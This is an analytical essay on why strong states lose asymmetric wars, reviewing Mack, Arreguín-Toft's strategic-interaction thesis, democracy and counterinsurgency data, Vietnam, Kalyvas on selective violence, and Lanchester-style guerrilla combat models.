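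The model also doesn't explain why a strong side that will quit after 10 years goes to war with an enemy that will last 20. The strong side must have misjudged the enemy's limit or its own, which fits Mack's remark that strong sides begin these wars very confident of victory.

### The search for a breaking point

American strategy in Vietnam assumed that North Vietnam would stop supporting the insurgency in the South after a certain number of casualties. According to Arreguín-Toft, the search for that number bitterly divided the Johnson administration, and by 1967 Defense Secretary McNamara had concluded that reaching it would mean something close to genocide.

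Steven Rosen's 1972 essay "War Power and the Willingness to Suffer" compared the two factors in its title, and Mack drew from it the idea that willingness to suffer is critical in such wars. John Mueller's 1980 article "The Search for the 'Breaking Point' in Vietnam" judged that the Vietnamese communists had accepted losses almost without historical precedent. American planners were therefore not foolish to expect them to stop, since nearly any other country would have.

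About 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War, or 0.03 percent of the 1965 US population. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put communist military deaths between 1954 and 1975 at 1.1 million, or about 3 percent of the roughly 35 million people who lived in North and South Vietnam in the mid-1960s. That is roughly a hundred times the American rate, though the comparison is crude because the Vietnamese figure covers more years and includes fighting that did not involve American troops.

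If the attrition model is right and deaths are the only losses that matter, the communists must have been willing to lose about a hundred times as much of their population for their aim as the Americans were for theirs. But this figure comes from the United States having quit first, so it can't also explain why the United States quit. Predicting the outcome of the next war requires a measure of resolve taken before the fighting starts, and nobody had one for North Vietnam in 1965.

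### Arreguín-Toft's objections

Mack's theory is attractive because it seems to supply such a measure. If the gap in power determines what each side has at stake, an analyst can work out the resolve of both from their populations and armies. Arreguín-Toft denies that power is a guide to resolve. Strong states often act as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. Before the South African War of 1899 to 1902, the British government reasoned that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route round the Cape, and the Cape on control of two small Boer republics in the interior. Britain then fought for nearly three years, despite an anti-war movement at home, and won.

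He makes a similar point about Vietnam. The United States came to see the fate of South Vietnam as a test of its credibility, and he thinks it limited the war because it feared China would intervene and start a third world war. He argues that North Vietnam's resolve came from nationalism and anger at the bombing, and had little to do with being the weaker side.

Mack has a partial answer. He accepted that a strong state can have powerful interests even when its survival is not at stake, and that the greater those interests are, the more it will resist withdrawing. He used this to explain why the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded and which feared that rebellion would spread, crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. As for China, a government that would rather lose a war than risk a larger one does have a limited stake in the smaller war.

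This answer saves the theory but weakens it. If a strong state's interest can be high or low for reasons unrelated to power, we can't infer resolve from the power ratio and have to find out what each government and its public care about. I find the remaining claim easier to believe, which is that a state that can withdraw is willing to sacrifice less than one that can't.

Mack treated the white governments of Rhodesia and South Africa as a separate case, because settlers with nowhere to go would fight as hard as the insurgents. He called overthrowing them extremely onerous. Rhodesia's white government nevertheless gave way in 1980 after a long guerrilla war, so a side with everything at stake can still give in.

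Arreguín-Toft also objects that public impatience needs time to build up, and that a difference in interests doesn't explain why some lopsided wars drag on while others end in weeks. Mack would accept this, since he assumed the insurgents had avoided destruction and asked only what happened next. But the gap is serious, because the attrition model also begins after both sides have survived the opening battles. Hungary had a great deal at stake in 1956 and was defeated before Soviet losses could matter.

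The third objection is that weak sides won less often in 1850 than in 1950. If a large advantage in power always made the strong side less determined, they should have won about as often in both periods. Mack would reply that nineteenth-century colonial wars were short. Most of the peoples whom Europe conquered met its armies in the open and lost quickly, so opposition had no time to form in London or Paris. That is plausible, but it means that something other than stakes changed between 1850 and 1950. Arreguín-Toft thinks it was the weak side's way of fighting.

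### Whether democracies are worse at it

Voters can punish a government for a costly war, and dictators face less of this pressure. Most of the best-known withdrawals on Mack's list were by democracies, including those from Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Palestine and Indonesia. Mack still thought the type of government was secondary. He argued that every state has to divide up its resources, and that in a closed state the dispute over them takes place within the elite, as it did in Portugal.

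In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom argues that democracies fight insurgents less effectively because they are more averse to violence and casualties. The book expands an argument he published in 2001 and studies France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. The three cases fit his argument, but all involve democracies that failed, so they don't show whether a dictatorship would have done better. The Soviet Union's failure in Afghanistan suggests that it might not have.

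Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, made this criticism of most earlier research. He added that democracies typically fight as outside occupiers in wars they chose, while autocracies typically fight rebels at home. Comparing their records without allowing for this difference would blame democracy for the difficulties of occupation. Lyall studied insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 using matching, a method that compares cases that are alike in other measured respects. He found no relationship between democracy and either the outcome or the length of the war.

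*Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000* (Zhukov 2007), an earlier draft paper, even found an advantage for democracies. It compared 191 insurgencies using two definitions of success. Under the lenient definition, the government only had to disrupt the insurgents' ability to keep operating, without the same group reviving within two years. Under the strict definition, the government also had to keep the region largely peaceful, and its own authority there unchallenged, for at least five years.

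| Government | Insurgencies | Lenient success | Strict success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy | 67 | 78% | 25% |
| Mixed regime | 56 | 52% | 9% |
| Autocracy | 68 | 38% | 15% |
| All | 191 | 56% | 17% |

After controlling for terrain, wealth, industry and other differences, Zhukov found that a democracy's odds of success under the lenient definition were still about four times an autocracy's. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Under the strict definition the advantage disappeared, and wealth, industrial output and military spending predicted success better. Democracies tend to be richer, so wealth may explain some of their better record. Zhukov also judged many of the outcomes himself from histories of each war, which leaves room for error because the century has few reliable figures.

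Democracies did badly when they fought to support an undemocratic government. Zhukov found only four successes, all British: two in Iraqi Kurdistan, one in Saudi Arabia and one in Oman. The American attempts in Haiti, Nicaragua and Vietnam all failed. His sample has only 20 wars in which the outside power and the government it was helping had different types of regime, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The local ally's corruption or brutality may have kept the insurgency supplied with recruits, whatever voters in the democracy thought.

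Getmansky's *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* (2013) examines which governments face insurgencies as well as which ones win. It uses data from 1950 to 2007 on countries with more than a million people, and counts conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year. Democracies were less likely to face an insurgency, but those that did were no more or less likely to win than other governments. Governments whose political systems tend to provide roads, schools and other public goods widely were less than half as likely as others to face one. Limits on a leader's power, which are supposed to put democracies at a disadvantage, made no detectable difference to whether an insurgency began or who won.

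Because of the selection effect, the democracies best at this kind of war may hardly appear in the record. The equal success rates in the wars that happened therefore can't prove that democracy makes no difference, but they are evidence against the idea that it's a severe handicap.

Getmansky's data can't settle the question for the wars Mack cared about, in which the stronger government can withdraw, because she left out foreign interventions such as the American war in Vietnam. For wars generally, *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) reports that democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts. That could be because the public runs out of patience, or because easy wars end early and only the hard ones last. To support the first explanation, a study would need to show that long wars hurt autocracies' chances of winning less than they hurt democracies'.

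Fighting abroad looks like a bigger handicap than being a democracy. In Zhukov's data, states fighting in a foreign country or a colony achieved strict success only 7 percent of the time, against 17 percent for all the wars, though their rate of lenient success matched the overall average of 56 percent. Their wars were also shorter, averaging 6.3 years compared with 10 for governments fighting at home, as one would expect if states that can leave do so sooner.

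Distance made no clear difference. Britain won a war against the Maori almost 19,000 kilometres from home, while Vietnam failed against the Khmer Rouge in neighbouring Cambodia. This supports Mack's view that what the foreign power has at stake matters more than the difficulty of supplying a distant army. But the rate of strict success may also be low because a foreign army can suppress an insurgency and still fail to get the population to cooperate with whoever governs next.

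### The American campaign against the Houthis

In 2025 a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen again tested how long the United States would keep fighting, this time without ground troops. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls the Yemeni capital and much of the country's north-west, had been attacking ships in and around the Red Sea since late 2023, in what they described as support for the Palestinians in Gaza. The United States began bombing them heavily in mid-March. In early May, after about seven weeks, President Trump announced that the bombing would stop, and Oman said it had brokered a ceasefire between the two sides. The Houthis kept firing at Israel, and in July they sank two merchant ships.

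American losses in this campaign were very small by the standards of Vietnam or Algeria. The United States lost several drones and two fighter jets that went into the sea from an aircraft carrier, and it spent somewhat over a billion dollars. In the attrition model, a side with such small losses can last a long time if it places much value on its aim. The United States stopped after seven weeks, which suggests that it didn't value its aim highly or had stopped believing that more bombing would work.

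The simpler part of Mack's argument applies here, since the strong side could stop whenever it liked and lost little by stopping. His account of division at home doesn't apply, because no protest movement forced the decision. The Houthis also weren't facing an occupation, which he thought was the source of a weak side's total stake.

Whether the United States lost depends on its aim. The July sinkings show that it failed to make the Red Sea safe for everyone's ships, but the ceasefire did stop attacks on American ships, and Trump presented the outcome as a Houthi surrender. A government that can reduce its aim to what it has already achieved can leave a war without admitting defeat. The Houthis could not have done this if an American army had been marching on their capital.

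## Matching one side's strategy against the other's

Arreguín-Toft argues that the length of a lopsided war usually depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. When both sides fight in the same way, the strong side wins, usually quickly. When they fight in different ways, the war drags on, and only then does the strong side's political vulnerability begin to hurt it. This strategic interaction thesis keeps Mack's mechanism but limits it to wars that last longer than the strong side expected.

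### The four pairings

Arreguín-Toft gives each side one direct strategy, which attacks the enemy's capacity to fight, and one indirect strategy, which attacks its will. He assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, though he acknowledges that the weaker side started eleven of the wars on his list.

The strong side can choose direct attack, which means capturing or destroying the enemy's forces, or what Ivan Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war for a military or political purpose. Barbarism consists above all of the murder, rape and torture of noncombatants, but it also includes concentration camps, reprisal shootings, chemical weapons and the bombing of targets with no military value. The weak side can choose direct defence, in which its forces try to stop the attacker's forces, or guerrilla warfare, an indirect strategy. Even Japan's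 1941 raid on Pearl Harbor counts as direct defence, because its purpose was to cripple the forces that a stronger enemy could send against Japan.

When a direct attack meets a direct defence, both sides want the same things, such as a capital city, a bridge or the destruction of the other army, and they roughly agree on what counts as losing. With nothing to offset its numbers, the strong side should win quickly. In 1991, for example, the Iraqi army tried to hold Kuwait and lost it within weeks.

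An army that attacks guerrillas directly has few targets. Because the fighters look like everyone else, the army kills bystanders while hunting for them, which brings the guerrillas more recruits. The guerrillas give up ground to gain time, since a longer war favours them. Arreguín-Toft compares this to Muhammad Ali's 1974 fight against the stronger George Foreman. Ali leaned on the ropes and let Foreman tire himself out with punches, then knocked him out in the eighth round.

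A side that chooses guerrilla warfare leaves its farms, families and holy places in the enemy's hands, because guerrillas can't defend a fixed place. That is tolerable only if the enemy shows restraint. After the British took the first Boer capital in March 1900, the remaining Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to keep fighting, and their faith in British civility swayed them towards a guerrilla war. Britain then moved Boer families into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the number of soldiers killed on both sides combined. France faced a similar choice in 1870, after Prussia had destroyed its main army. It had the terrain and popular support for a guerrilla war but surrendered when it was about to lose Paris.

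When the strong side uses barbarism against a direct defence, it usually relies on bombing, blockade or siege to break the will of a population whose army is still fighting. Arreguín-Toft expects the weak side to win, because these methods are slow and tend to make people angrier, as the German bombing of London did.

The strong side should also win when it uses barbarism against guerrillas, because it destroys what they depend on. Russia fought the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in the Murid War of 1830 to 1859. Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns in thick beech forest and raided Russian forts from mountain strongholds that only heavy artillery could break. The Russians eventually felled most of the forest and destroyed the strongholds with artillery, and resistance soon collapsed.

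The rule that the stronger side is favoured when both sides use the same kind of strategy combines two different mechanisms. When regular armies fight each other, the larger one has the advantage because nothing offsets its numbers. Brutality helps a strong side against guerrillas because it removes their shelter and food. It isn't obvious that wars against guerrillas should be short, even when the strong side uses brutality, and the Murid War lasted 29 years.

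Delay also hurts a strong side in a way that Mack's account of competing priorities doesn't cover. Everyone expects a government with fifty times its enemy's power to win quickly. When it doesn't, its leaders must either escalate, which makes the war more expensive, or look incompetent. Some turn to brutality because it saves their own soldiers' lives, and then risk a scandal at home or intervention from abroad.

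### What the test found

Arreguín-Toft read the history of each war and coded both sides' strategies. He coded the strong side as using barbarism if it systematically targeted noncombatants, used illegal weapons, or continued a bombing campaign that killed civilians after its own assessments had cast serious doubt on the results. He then classified each war as same-approach or opposite-approach.

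Strong sides won 76 percent of the same-approach wars, and weak sides won 63 percent of the opposite-approach wars. By a standard statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, as the theory predicts, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 years for same-approach wars.

The following table counts the wars on the published list by period, based on the year each began. It leaves out the 28 wars with no code for strategy or outcome.

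| Wars begun | Same-approach wars | Weak side won | Opposite-approach wars | Weak side won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1850 | 30 | 2 (7%) | 2 | 2 |
| 1850–1899 | 62 | 11 (18%) | 7 | 3 |
| 1900–1949 | 25 | 10 (40%) | 5 | 2 |
| 1950 or later | 30 | 12 (40%) | 8 | 7 |
| All | 147 | 35 (24%) | 22 | 14 (64%) |

The finding about opposite-approach wars rests on only 22 cases, so recoding the outcome of a single war changes the weak side's success rate by four or five percentage points. Also, 35 of the weak sides' 49 victories, or 71 percent, came in same-approach wars, which they should have lost under the theory.

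Always predicting a win for the strong side is correct for 120 of these 169 wars. Predicting a strong-side win when both sides used the same approach, and a weak-side win otherwise, is correct for 126. On the logarithmic score, knowing whether the strategies matched reduces the baseline's error by about 6.5 percent, slightly less than the 8 percent from knowing the half-century in which the war began. Knowing both reduces it by about 17 percent, but that rule fits eight separate success rates to 169 wars, so this figure overstates its accuracy.

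These figures are compatible with strategy having a large effect. A weak side was more than two and a half times as likely to win when the approaches differed. But they differed in only 13 percent of the wars, so this advantage can't account for most of the outcomes.

A weak side may be able to keep avoiding battle only because it has a generous foreign backer. Arreguín-Toft checked this by looking at weak sides that received no outside support short of troops. They were still three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed as when they matched. So foreign aid can't be the whole explanation, though the check doesn't measure how much aid helps and wouldn't detect weapons that rebels bought from private dealers.

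The check also does not cover foreign forces that fought. In three of the 14 opposite-approach wars that weak sides won, a great power was also fighting their enemy. Britain, France and Russia destroyed the Ottoman fleet at Navarino in 1827, during the Greek War of Independence. The Arab Revolt of 1916 to 1918 ran alongside a British campaign against the Ottomans, and the United States destroyed Spain's squadron in Manila Bay during the Philippine rebellion of 1896 to 1898. Without these three wars, the weak side's record in opposite-approach wars falls to 11 wins in 19, or 58 percent.

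### Four wars in Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft chose Vietnam as his detailed case study because it is the best case for Mack's theory. He divides the American war of 1965 to 1973 into four contests that overlapped in time, each with its own pairing of strategies.

Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, began in March 1965 and ended a week before the presidential election of November 1968. It was meant mainly to hurt the North enough to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The North defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft, radar and anti-aircraft missiles. Defense Secretary McNamara reported that the destroyed targets had no military value, and the bombing never led the North's leaders to consider changing their war aims. Because the United States kept bombing, and killing civilians, after learning this, Arreguín-Toft codes the campaign as barbarism. The two sides'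 approaches were opposite, the United States lost, and the war grew longer.

On the ground, regular units fought each other from 1965 to 1969, in battles such as Ia Drang in the autumn of 1965. This was direct attack against direct defence, and American forces won almost every time. Northern commanders studied the battles and concluded that the Americans would destroy any large unit that met them without a great local advantage. They adapted by fighting so close that the Americans couldn't call in artillery or aircraft without hitting their own men, and by shifting more effort to the guerrilla war.

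The US Army first fought the guerrillas with search-and-destroy missions, in which regular units looked for enemy concentrations and attacked them. This was direct attack against an indirect defence. The army relied so heavily on shells and bombs that it killed many villagers and lost the goodwill of others. Arreguín-Toft counts this contest as an American defeat.

The US Marines in the northern mountains instead used combined action platoons, which lived alongside village militias, secured one village, and patrolled outwards in widening circles until they met the patrols of the next platoon. The method worked and stayed within the laws of war, but it was slow and showed villagers that their own government couldn't protect them.

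The last contest set American barbarism against guerrilla warfare. Arreguín-Toft includes two programmes in it. Strategic Hamlets forced villagers into fortified settlements. Corrupt officials often stole the money and supplies meant for the villagers, many of whom went over to the insurgents. Phoenix used intelligence to find and kill the insurgency's leaders. A later Vietnamese foreign minister admitted that it had wiped out many communist bases in the South. Arreguín-Toft counts this contest as an American win because of Phoenix.

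Arreguín-Toft's dates are a problem. The South Vietnamese government ran the Strategic Hamlets mainly in 1962 and 1963, before American combat troops arrived. His suggestion that Phoenix may have provoked the Tet offensive of early 1968 looks doubtful, because Phoenix started in 1967 and most of its killings came after Tet. The effect of Phoenix is also hard to judge, because the insurgents had just suffered terrible losses in the offensive. Arreguín-Toft himself argues that Tet had weakened the enemy so much that American forces would have looked effective whatever they did. He makes this argument against the historian Lewis Sorley, who credits Creighton Abrams, the American commander after Tet, with a successful new strategy.

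By his count, the United States won two of the contests and lost two. He codes the whole war as opposite-approach because he thinks that, on balance, the direct attacks on guerrillas decided it. But the list at the end of the same article codes Vietnam as same-approach. This is probably a mistake, and correcting it changes little, since the weak side's record in opposite-approach wars becomes 15 wins in 23, or 65 percent. Still, either code is defensible because the war contained all four pairings.

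Mack and Arreguín-Toft both think that American opinion forced the withdrawal from Vietnam, but Arreguín-Toft adds a reason why the war lasted long enough for opinion to turn. The North had one force trained for regular battle and another trained for guerrilla war, and it could shift its effort between them, while most of the US military had trained for a land war in Europe and adjusted slowly. This explains the war's length well, but we still need a difference in resolve to explain why the long war exhausted the Americans before the North Vietnamese, who lost far more people.

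### Whether strategy explains the trend

In the introduction to his 2005 book, Arreguín-Toft says any theory of asymmetric wars should explain both why strong sides lose and why they lose more often than they used to. He thinks Mack's theory doesn't explain the increase.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation borrows from the realist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that rival states come to resemble one another because they copy what works for others. Arreguín-Toft thinks this copying happens region by region. After 1945 the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built armoured forces to destroy other armies quickly, following the German blitzkrieg. Insurgents in Algeria, Vietnam, Cuba, Malaya and the Philippines took Mao's long guerrilla war as their model. Neither group could easily change its approach, because an army's equipment and training suit one kind of war. The superpowers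 also had good reason to prepare for a war in Europe, where they most feared one. As forces following the two models fought each other more often, strong sides should have lost more often.

Opposite-approach wars did become more common. They made up 5.9 percent of the cases from 1800 to 1849, then 10.1 percent, then 16.1 percent, and 22.2 percent from 1950 to 1998. The change is in the right direction, but it is much too small. The size of its effect follows from the success rates in the 2001 article, where weak sides won 24 percent of same-approach wars and 63 percent of the others:

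expected weak-side share of wins = 24% × share of same-approach wars + 63% × share of opposite-approach wars

This gives 26 percent for 1800 to 1849 and 33 percent for the years since 1950. According to the 2005 book, the weak side's actual share rose from 11.8 to 51.2 percent, so the shift in strategies accounts for about 6 of the 39 points, or one-sixth of the rise. Arreguín-Toft doesn't report this calculation, which combines the article's success rates with the book's outcomes for a slightly different set of wars. But the differences between the lists are too small to explain the gap. For strategy alone to produce a weak-side share of 51 percent, about 70 percent of the wars since 1950 would have had to be opposite-approach.

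Most of the increase came within the same-approach wars. Weak sides won 2 of the 30 that began before 1850 and 12 of the 30 that began in 1950 or later. Six of these 12 were wars between the regular armies of states, such as Korea and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Some of these six were draws, which count as failures for the strong side. The other six were Algeria, Cyprus, Vietnam, Eritrea, Afghanistan and Chechnya.

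In all six of those, the weak side relied at least partly on guerrillas. If the strong side fought the guerrillas with barbarism, as the code implies for most of the six, it should have won under the theory. Arreguín-Toft presents the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as something his theory helps to explain, although it is an exception on the 2001 list.

He gives a partial answer in the article's conclusion, writing that barbarism can beat guerrillas militarily but always backfires on a side that wants long-term political control, and citing French torture in Algeria. That is plausible for Algeria, but it makes the outcome depend on what the strong side wants after the fighting, which the four pairings leave out. It might also explain part of the trend. Russia could destroy a society's means of resistance in the Caucasus in the 1850s with few consequences abroad or at home, but France could not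 do so in the 1950s. The published codes can't be used to test this, because they don't distinguish barbarism against guerrillas from one regular army fighting another.

The spread of guerrilla war may also have another cause. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) found that most civil wars during the Cold War were insurgencies, while most afterwards were either conventional wars with front lines or wars between lightly armed militias. They attribute the change to the end of superpower aid. The United States and the Soviet Union had armed both governments and rebels, which kept governments too strong for rebels to fight in the open but made rebels strong enough to fight as guerrillas. When the aid stopped, many of these wars could not continue. If this is right, guerrilla war stayed common partly because of superpower aid and may have passed its peak, whereas it should have kept spreading if rebels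 were copying Mao's success.

### Did the strategies cause the outcomes?

Arreguín-Toft knew who had won each war when he coded how it was fought, which could have affected his judgement, most easily in wars where a strong side defeated guerrillas. Most colonial armies committed atrocities, and a coder who knows that the army won may be more willing to call them systematic. The war would then count as a same-approach win for the strong side, as the theory predicts.

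The difference between the two kinds of war would vanish if 26 of the 112 same-approach wars that strong sides won were really opposite-approach wars, or if 11 of the 14 opposite-approach wars that weak sides won were really same-approach wars. Eleven coding errors in 14 is hard to believe. Twenty-six in 112 is unlikely but possible, because many of the 112 were colonial campaigns with poor records. Ideally, coders who don't know the outcomes would classify the wars again, but they would recognise many of the wars and know who won.

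A harder problem is that a weak side's circumstances influence its choice of strategy. Plettner (2019) argues in *The Strategy of Civil Conflict* that a rebel group's capabilities determine its tactics. Guerrilla warfare, as Arreguín-Toft defines it, also requires sanctuary and popular support. Mountains and a friendly population would help a weak side survive however it fought, and they also make it more likely to choose guerrilla warfare. Some of the success that Arreguín-Toft attributes to strategy in his table may therefore be due to terrain and popular support.

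Another distortion works in the opposite direction, because weakness itself pushes fighters into guerrilla war. *Asymmetry Is Strategy, Strategy Is Asymmetry* (Milevski, 2014) notes that the Taliban in Helmand, Afghanistan, returned to guerrilla tactics only after disastrous frontal assaults on British bases. If the sides in the worst position are the ones that turn to guerrilla warfare, comparing success rates will make it look less useful than it is. It isn't clear which of the two distortions is larger.

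Arreguín-Toft's claim about training supports his argument more than he seems to notice. The United States built its army for a war in Europe, for reasons unrelated to Vietnam. To that extent, whatever made Vietnam hard to win didn't also determine the Americans' initial strategy there. A study could use this by comparing strong armies shaped by distant rivals with armies shaped by their own insurgencies.

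He once tested the effect of matching with a computer game of American football, in which the plays were assigned rather than chosen for a reason. He simulated sets of 100 plays, varied only how the attacking play matched the defensive one, and found that the match had a statistically significant effect. His advisers and editors persuaded him to leave the experiment out of the book, but he described it in a comment beneath a favorable review by Richardson (2011) in *Book Review*. The experiment shows that matching can matter when two teams have equal numbers and don't choose their own plays, but not how much it matters in a war.

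Giving each war a single code also loses information, because 39 of the 173 wars contained more than one pairing of strategies. When one pairing followed another, Arreguín-Toft used the last, so the South African War counts as same-approach because it ended with the British using concentration camps against guerrillas. When pairings ran at the same time, as in Vietnam, he averaged them. He argues that using a single code makes the test harder for his theory, because strong sides have more resources to recover from a failed strategy, and a single code hides the failure.

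The figures support his claim. When he counted each pairing within a war separately, weak sides won 78.4 percent of the opposite-approach contests and 23.1 percent of the others, and this gap is wider than the one for whole wars. But contests within one war aren't independent of each other. Losing sides also tend to change strategy, so a change of strategy can itself look like evidence of defeat. Counting only the last pairing is similarly biased, because a strong side that keeps trying strategies until one works will always end with the one that worked.

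The list of strategies also leaves out conciliation, or winning hearts and minds. Another reader commenting on Richardson's review asked why a theory in which the strong side beats guerrillas through barbarism ends by recommending discriminate force and political reform. Arreguín-Toft replied that barbarism ought to work in theory but that his analysis found it didn't in practice. He added that conciliation is the other main indirect strategy. The 2001 article had instead treated it as a way of ending wars, one that affected the outcome of eight of them, including the British campaign in Malaya.

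Counting conciliation as an indirect strategy removes the moral difficulty but creates a logical one. If the strong side uses conciliation against guerrillas, both sides are fighting indirectly, so by Arreguín-Toft's theory the strong side should win quickly. The Marine platoons in Vietnam fought in roughly this way, but he says that their method could work only in the long run and that time favoured the insurgents. He advises strong states to prepare the public for a long war, which is sensible but implies that matching the insurgents' approach doesn't always bring a quick result.

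### How often guerrillas win

The published results don't show how often guerrilla warfare itself succeeds, because the codes record only whether the two approaches matched. The best separate evidence is in *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014), which covers 147 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004 and a second dataset of 903 years of conflict. It compares insurgencies with conventional civil wars, where both sides have heavy weapons and there are clear front lines, and with wars where both sides are poorly armed.

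Insurgencies lasted significantly longer than other kinds of war, as Arreguín-Toft would expect. But governments tended to win them, and rebels had their best chance in conventional wars. The study describes its finding on winners as weaker than its others, and suggests as an explanation that guerrilla warfare makes a rebellion easier to start and sustain without making victory more likely.

This doesn't refute Arreguín-Toft, because the two studies compare different things. Rebels who can fight a conventional war usually have much larger forces, so comparing them with guerrillas is partly a comparison of stronger rebels with weaker ones. A group that would lose quickly in open battle may still do better as guerrillas. There is also a selection effect if guerrilla warfare allows hopeless rebellions to last long enough to count as civil wars, because their defeats are then included in its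 record.

The findings do count against his claim that delay favours the weak. In civil wars, delay has often favoured the government, which cannot withdraw as a foreign power can. Milevski likewise thinks the old saying that insurgents win if they don't lose holds only against a foreign power that must leave sooner or later, and he offers Sri Lanka as a counterexample. Arreguín-Toft lists the Tamil rebellion there, from 1983 to 1990, as an opposite-approach war that the weak side won, but the Sri Lankan government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

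Milevski argues that guerrillas can stop a stronger army from controlling events but can't take control themselves, so they have to wait for the enemy to give up. Mao, the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap and Che Guevara all expected guerrillas to become something closer to a regular army before they could take power. T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who fought with the Arabs against the Ottomans, didn't plan such a change, but General Allenby's regular army was fighting the same enemy.

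## Finding fighters who hide among civilians

Guerrillas can refuse battle only as long as the stronger army can't find them. An army that knew which houses they slept in could arrest most of them in a few nights with a fraction of its men. But fighters who wear no uniform and avoid battle are hard to tell from civilians. This difficulty, called the identification problem, may explain much of why material power predicts the results of insurgencies so poorly.

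The neighbours usually know who the fighters are. Whether they tell the army depends largely on what would happen to them afterwards.

### Control and information

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas built a theory of civil war around this choice in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). He calls violence selective when an armed group punishes people for something they did, such as hiding a guerrilla, and indiscriminate when it punishes them for where they live or who they are related to. A selective army may still kill many people, since the term describes only how it picks its victims.

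Suppose an army kills 10 percent of the villagers who help guerrillas and leaves everyone else alone. Staying out of the war is then safer than helping. If the army instead shells the whole village and kills 5 percent of everyone, staying out gives no protection. If the guerrillas can also warn their supporters before the shells land, joining them may be the safest choice.

To punish selectively, an army needs names, and it gets them mostly from denunciations. A patrol that visits by day and returns to its base at dusk leaves its informers unprotected from the guerrillas. Troops who stay in the village can protect informers, so they learn more names and punish the right people. This deters others from helping the guerrillas and strengthens the army's control. On this account, villagers often cooperate with whoever controls the village, whatever they think of that side's cause.

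Kalyvas's theory predicts that selective killing is most common where one side dominates but the other can still get in. Where one side has complete control, few of its enemies are left to denounce, and where the two sides are equally strong, people don't dare to inform because the other side could take revenge the same night. Kalyvas tested this against killings in villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the German occupation of the 1940s, and the pattern broadly matched. He reconstructed who had controlled each village from archives and interviews decades later, so the test depends partly on people's memories.

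An army can also make fighters easier to identify by moving the civilians, as Britain did in Malaya between 1948 and 1960. Hickey's *Counterinsurgency Operations in Malaya, 1948-60* credits the British success to central coordination of the army, the police and the civil government, and to the resettlement of 500,000 Chinese peasants in new villages, which cut the guerrillas off from the people. Once the peasants had moved, anyone still living at the jungle's edge was a more likely suspect. South Vietnam's Strategic Hamlets applied a similar idea and failed.

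### The arithmetic of firing blind

A simple mathematical model shows how much hiding helps. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles with equations in which each side's losses depend on the numbers and effectiveness of the other. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives the basic results. If both sides can see their targets, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. When 1,000 regulars meet 50 equally good guerrillas in the open, the regulars have 400 times the fighting strength and destroy the guerrillas while losing about one man.

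S. J. Deitchman changed one assumption in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, published in 1962. Kisi and Hirose (1966), in *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement*, describe his situation as an ambush, in which the guerrillas fire on regulars in full view, while the regulars fire back blindly into the area where they think the guerrillas are. With *R* regulars and *G* guerrillas still fighting,

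regulars lost per day = *ρ* × *G*

guerrillas lost per day = *γ* × *R* × *G*

Here *ρ* is the number of regulars that one guerrilla kills in a day, and *γ* measures how deadly the blind fire is. The second line includes *G* because shells that land at random hit more people when more people are there.

Dividing the second line by the first shows that the guerrillas lose *γR*/*ρ* of their own for every regular they kill. This cost falls steadily to zero as the regulars die, so on average it is half its starting value. Destroying all *R* regulars therefore costs the guerrillas *R* × *γR*/2*ρ* fighters, and they win if they have more than that to begin with:

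*ρG* > *γR*²/2

*Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) derives the same condition by showing that, in this notation, *γR*² − 2*ρG* stays constant throughout the fight. If it starts negative, the regulars run out first.

Against 1,000 regulars, with *ρ* at 0.01 and *γ* at 0.000001, more than 50 guerrillas would win. A hundred guerrillas would destroy all the regulars and still have 50 left, despite starting outnumbered ten to one. If *γ* were a hundred times larger, the guerrillas would need more than 5,000 fighters to win.

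*γ* depends mainly on how large an area the guerrillas might be in. Suppose each regular fires one shell a day that kills everyone within 10 square metres. If the guerrillas could be anywhere in 10 square kilometres, each shell has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a given guerrilla, so *γ* is 0.000001. An informer who narrows the area to a tenth of a square kilometre, roughly the size of a hamlet, raises *γ* a hundredfold. Without him, the army would need 10,000 regulars instead of 1,000 to be equally hard for the guerrillas to defeat.

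Extra troops help in this model, and doubling the regulars quadruples the number of guerrillas needed to beat them. By that measure, doubling the army helps more than halving the search area. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay find something similar in a related set of models, where more units and better weapons are preferable to better targeting unless the targeting is poor. Targeting against guerrillas usually is poor, and a good source can improve it by a larger factor than any government could expand its army.

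Blind fire also becomes less effective as the number of guerrillas falls, because the shells hit fewer of them. Even when the regulars are winning, killing the last guerrillas takes a very long time. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* applies the same assumption to both sides of a revolt, so that each side gains ground in proportion to the number of attackers multiplied by the number of defenders. Under this assumption, even a large attacker has difficulty suppressing a small force spread through the population.

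The model puts numbers on Mack's dilemma of whether to spread out or concentrate. Dividing the army makes its position worse. If the 1,000 regulars split into ten garrisons that each fire into the whole 10 square kilometres, just over 5 guerrillas are enough to beat all ten, compared with 50 when the regulars stay together. That is about half a guerrilla per garrison, which shows that the model doesn't suit such tiny forces. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* adds that guerrillas who want to save as many of their own as possible should all attack the garrison that takes the fewest to beat.

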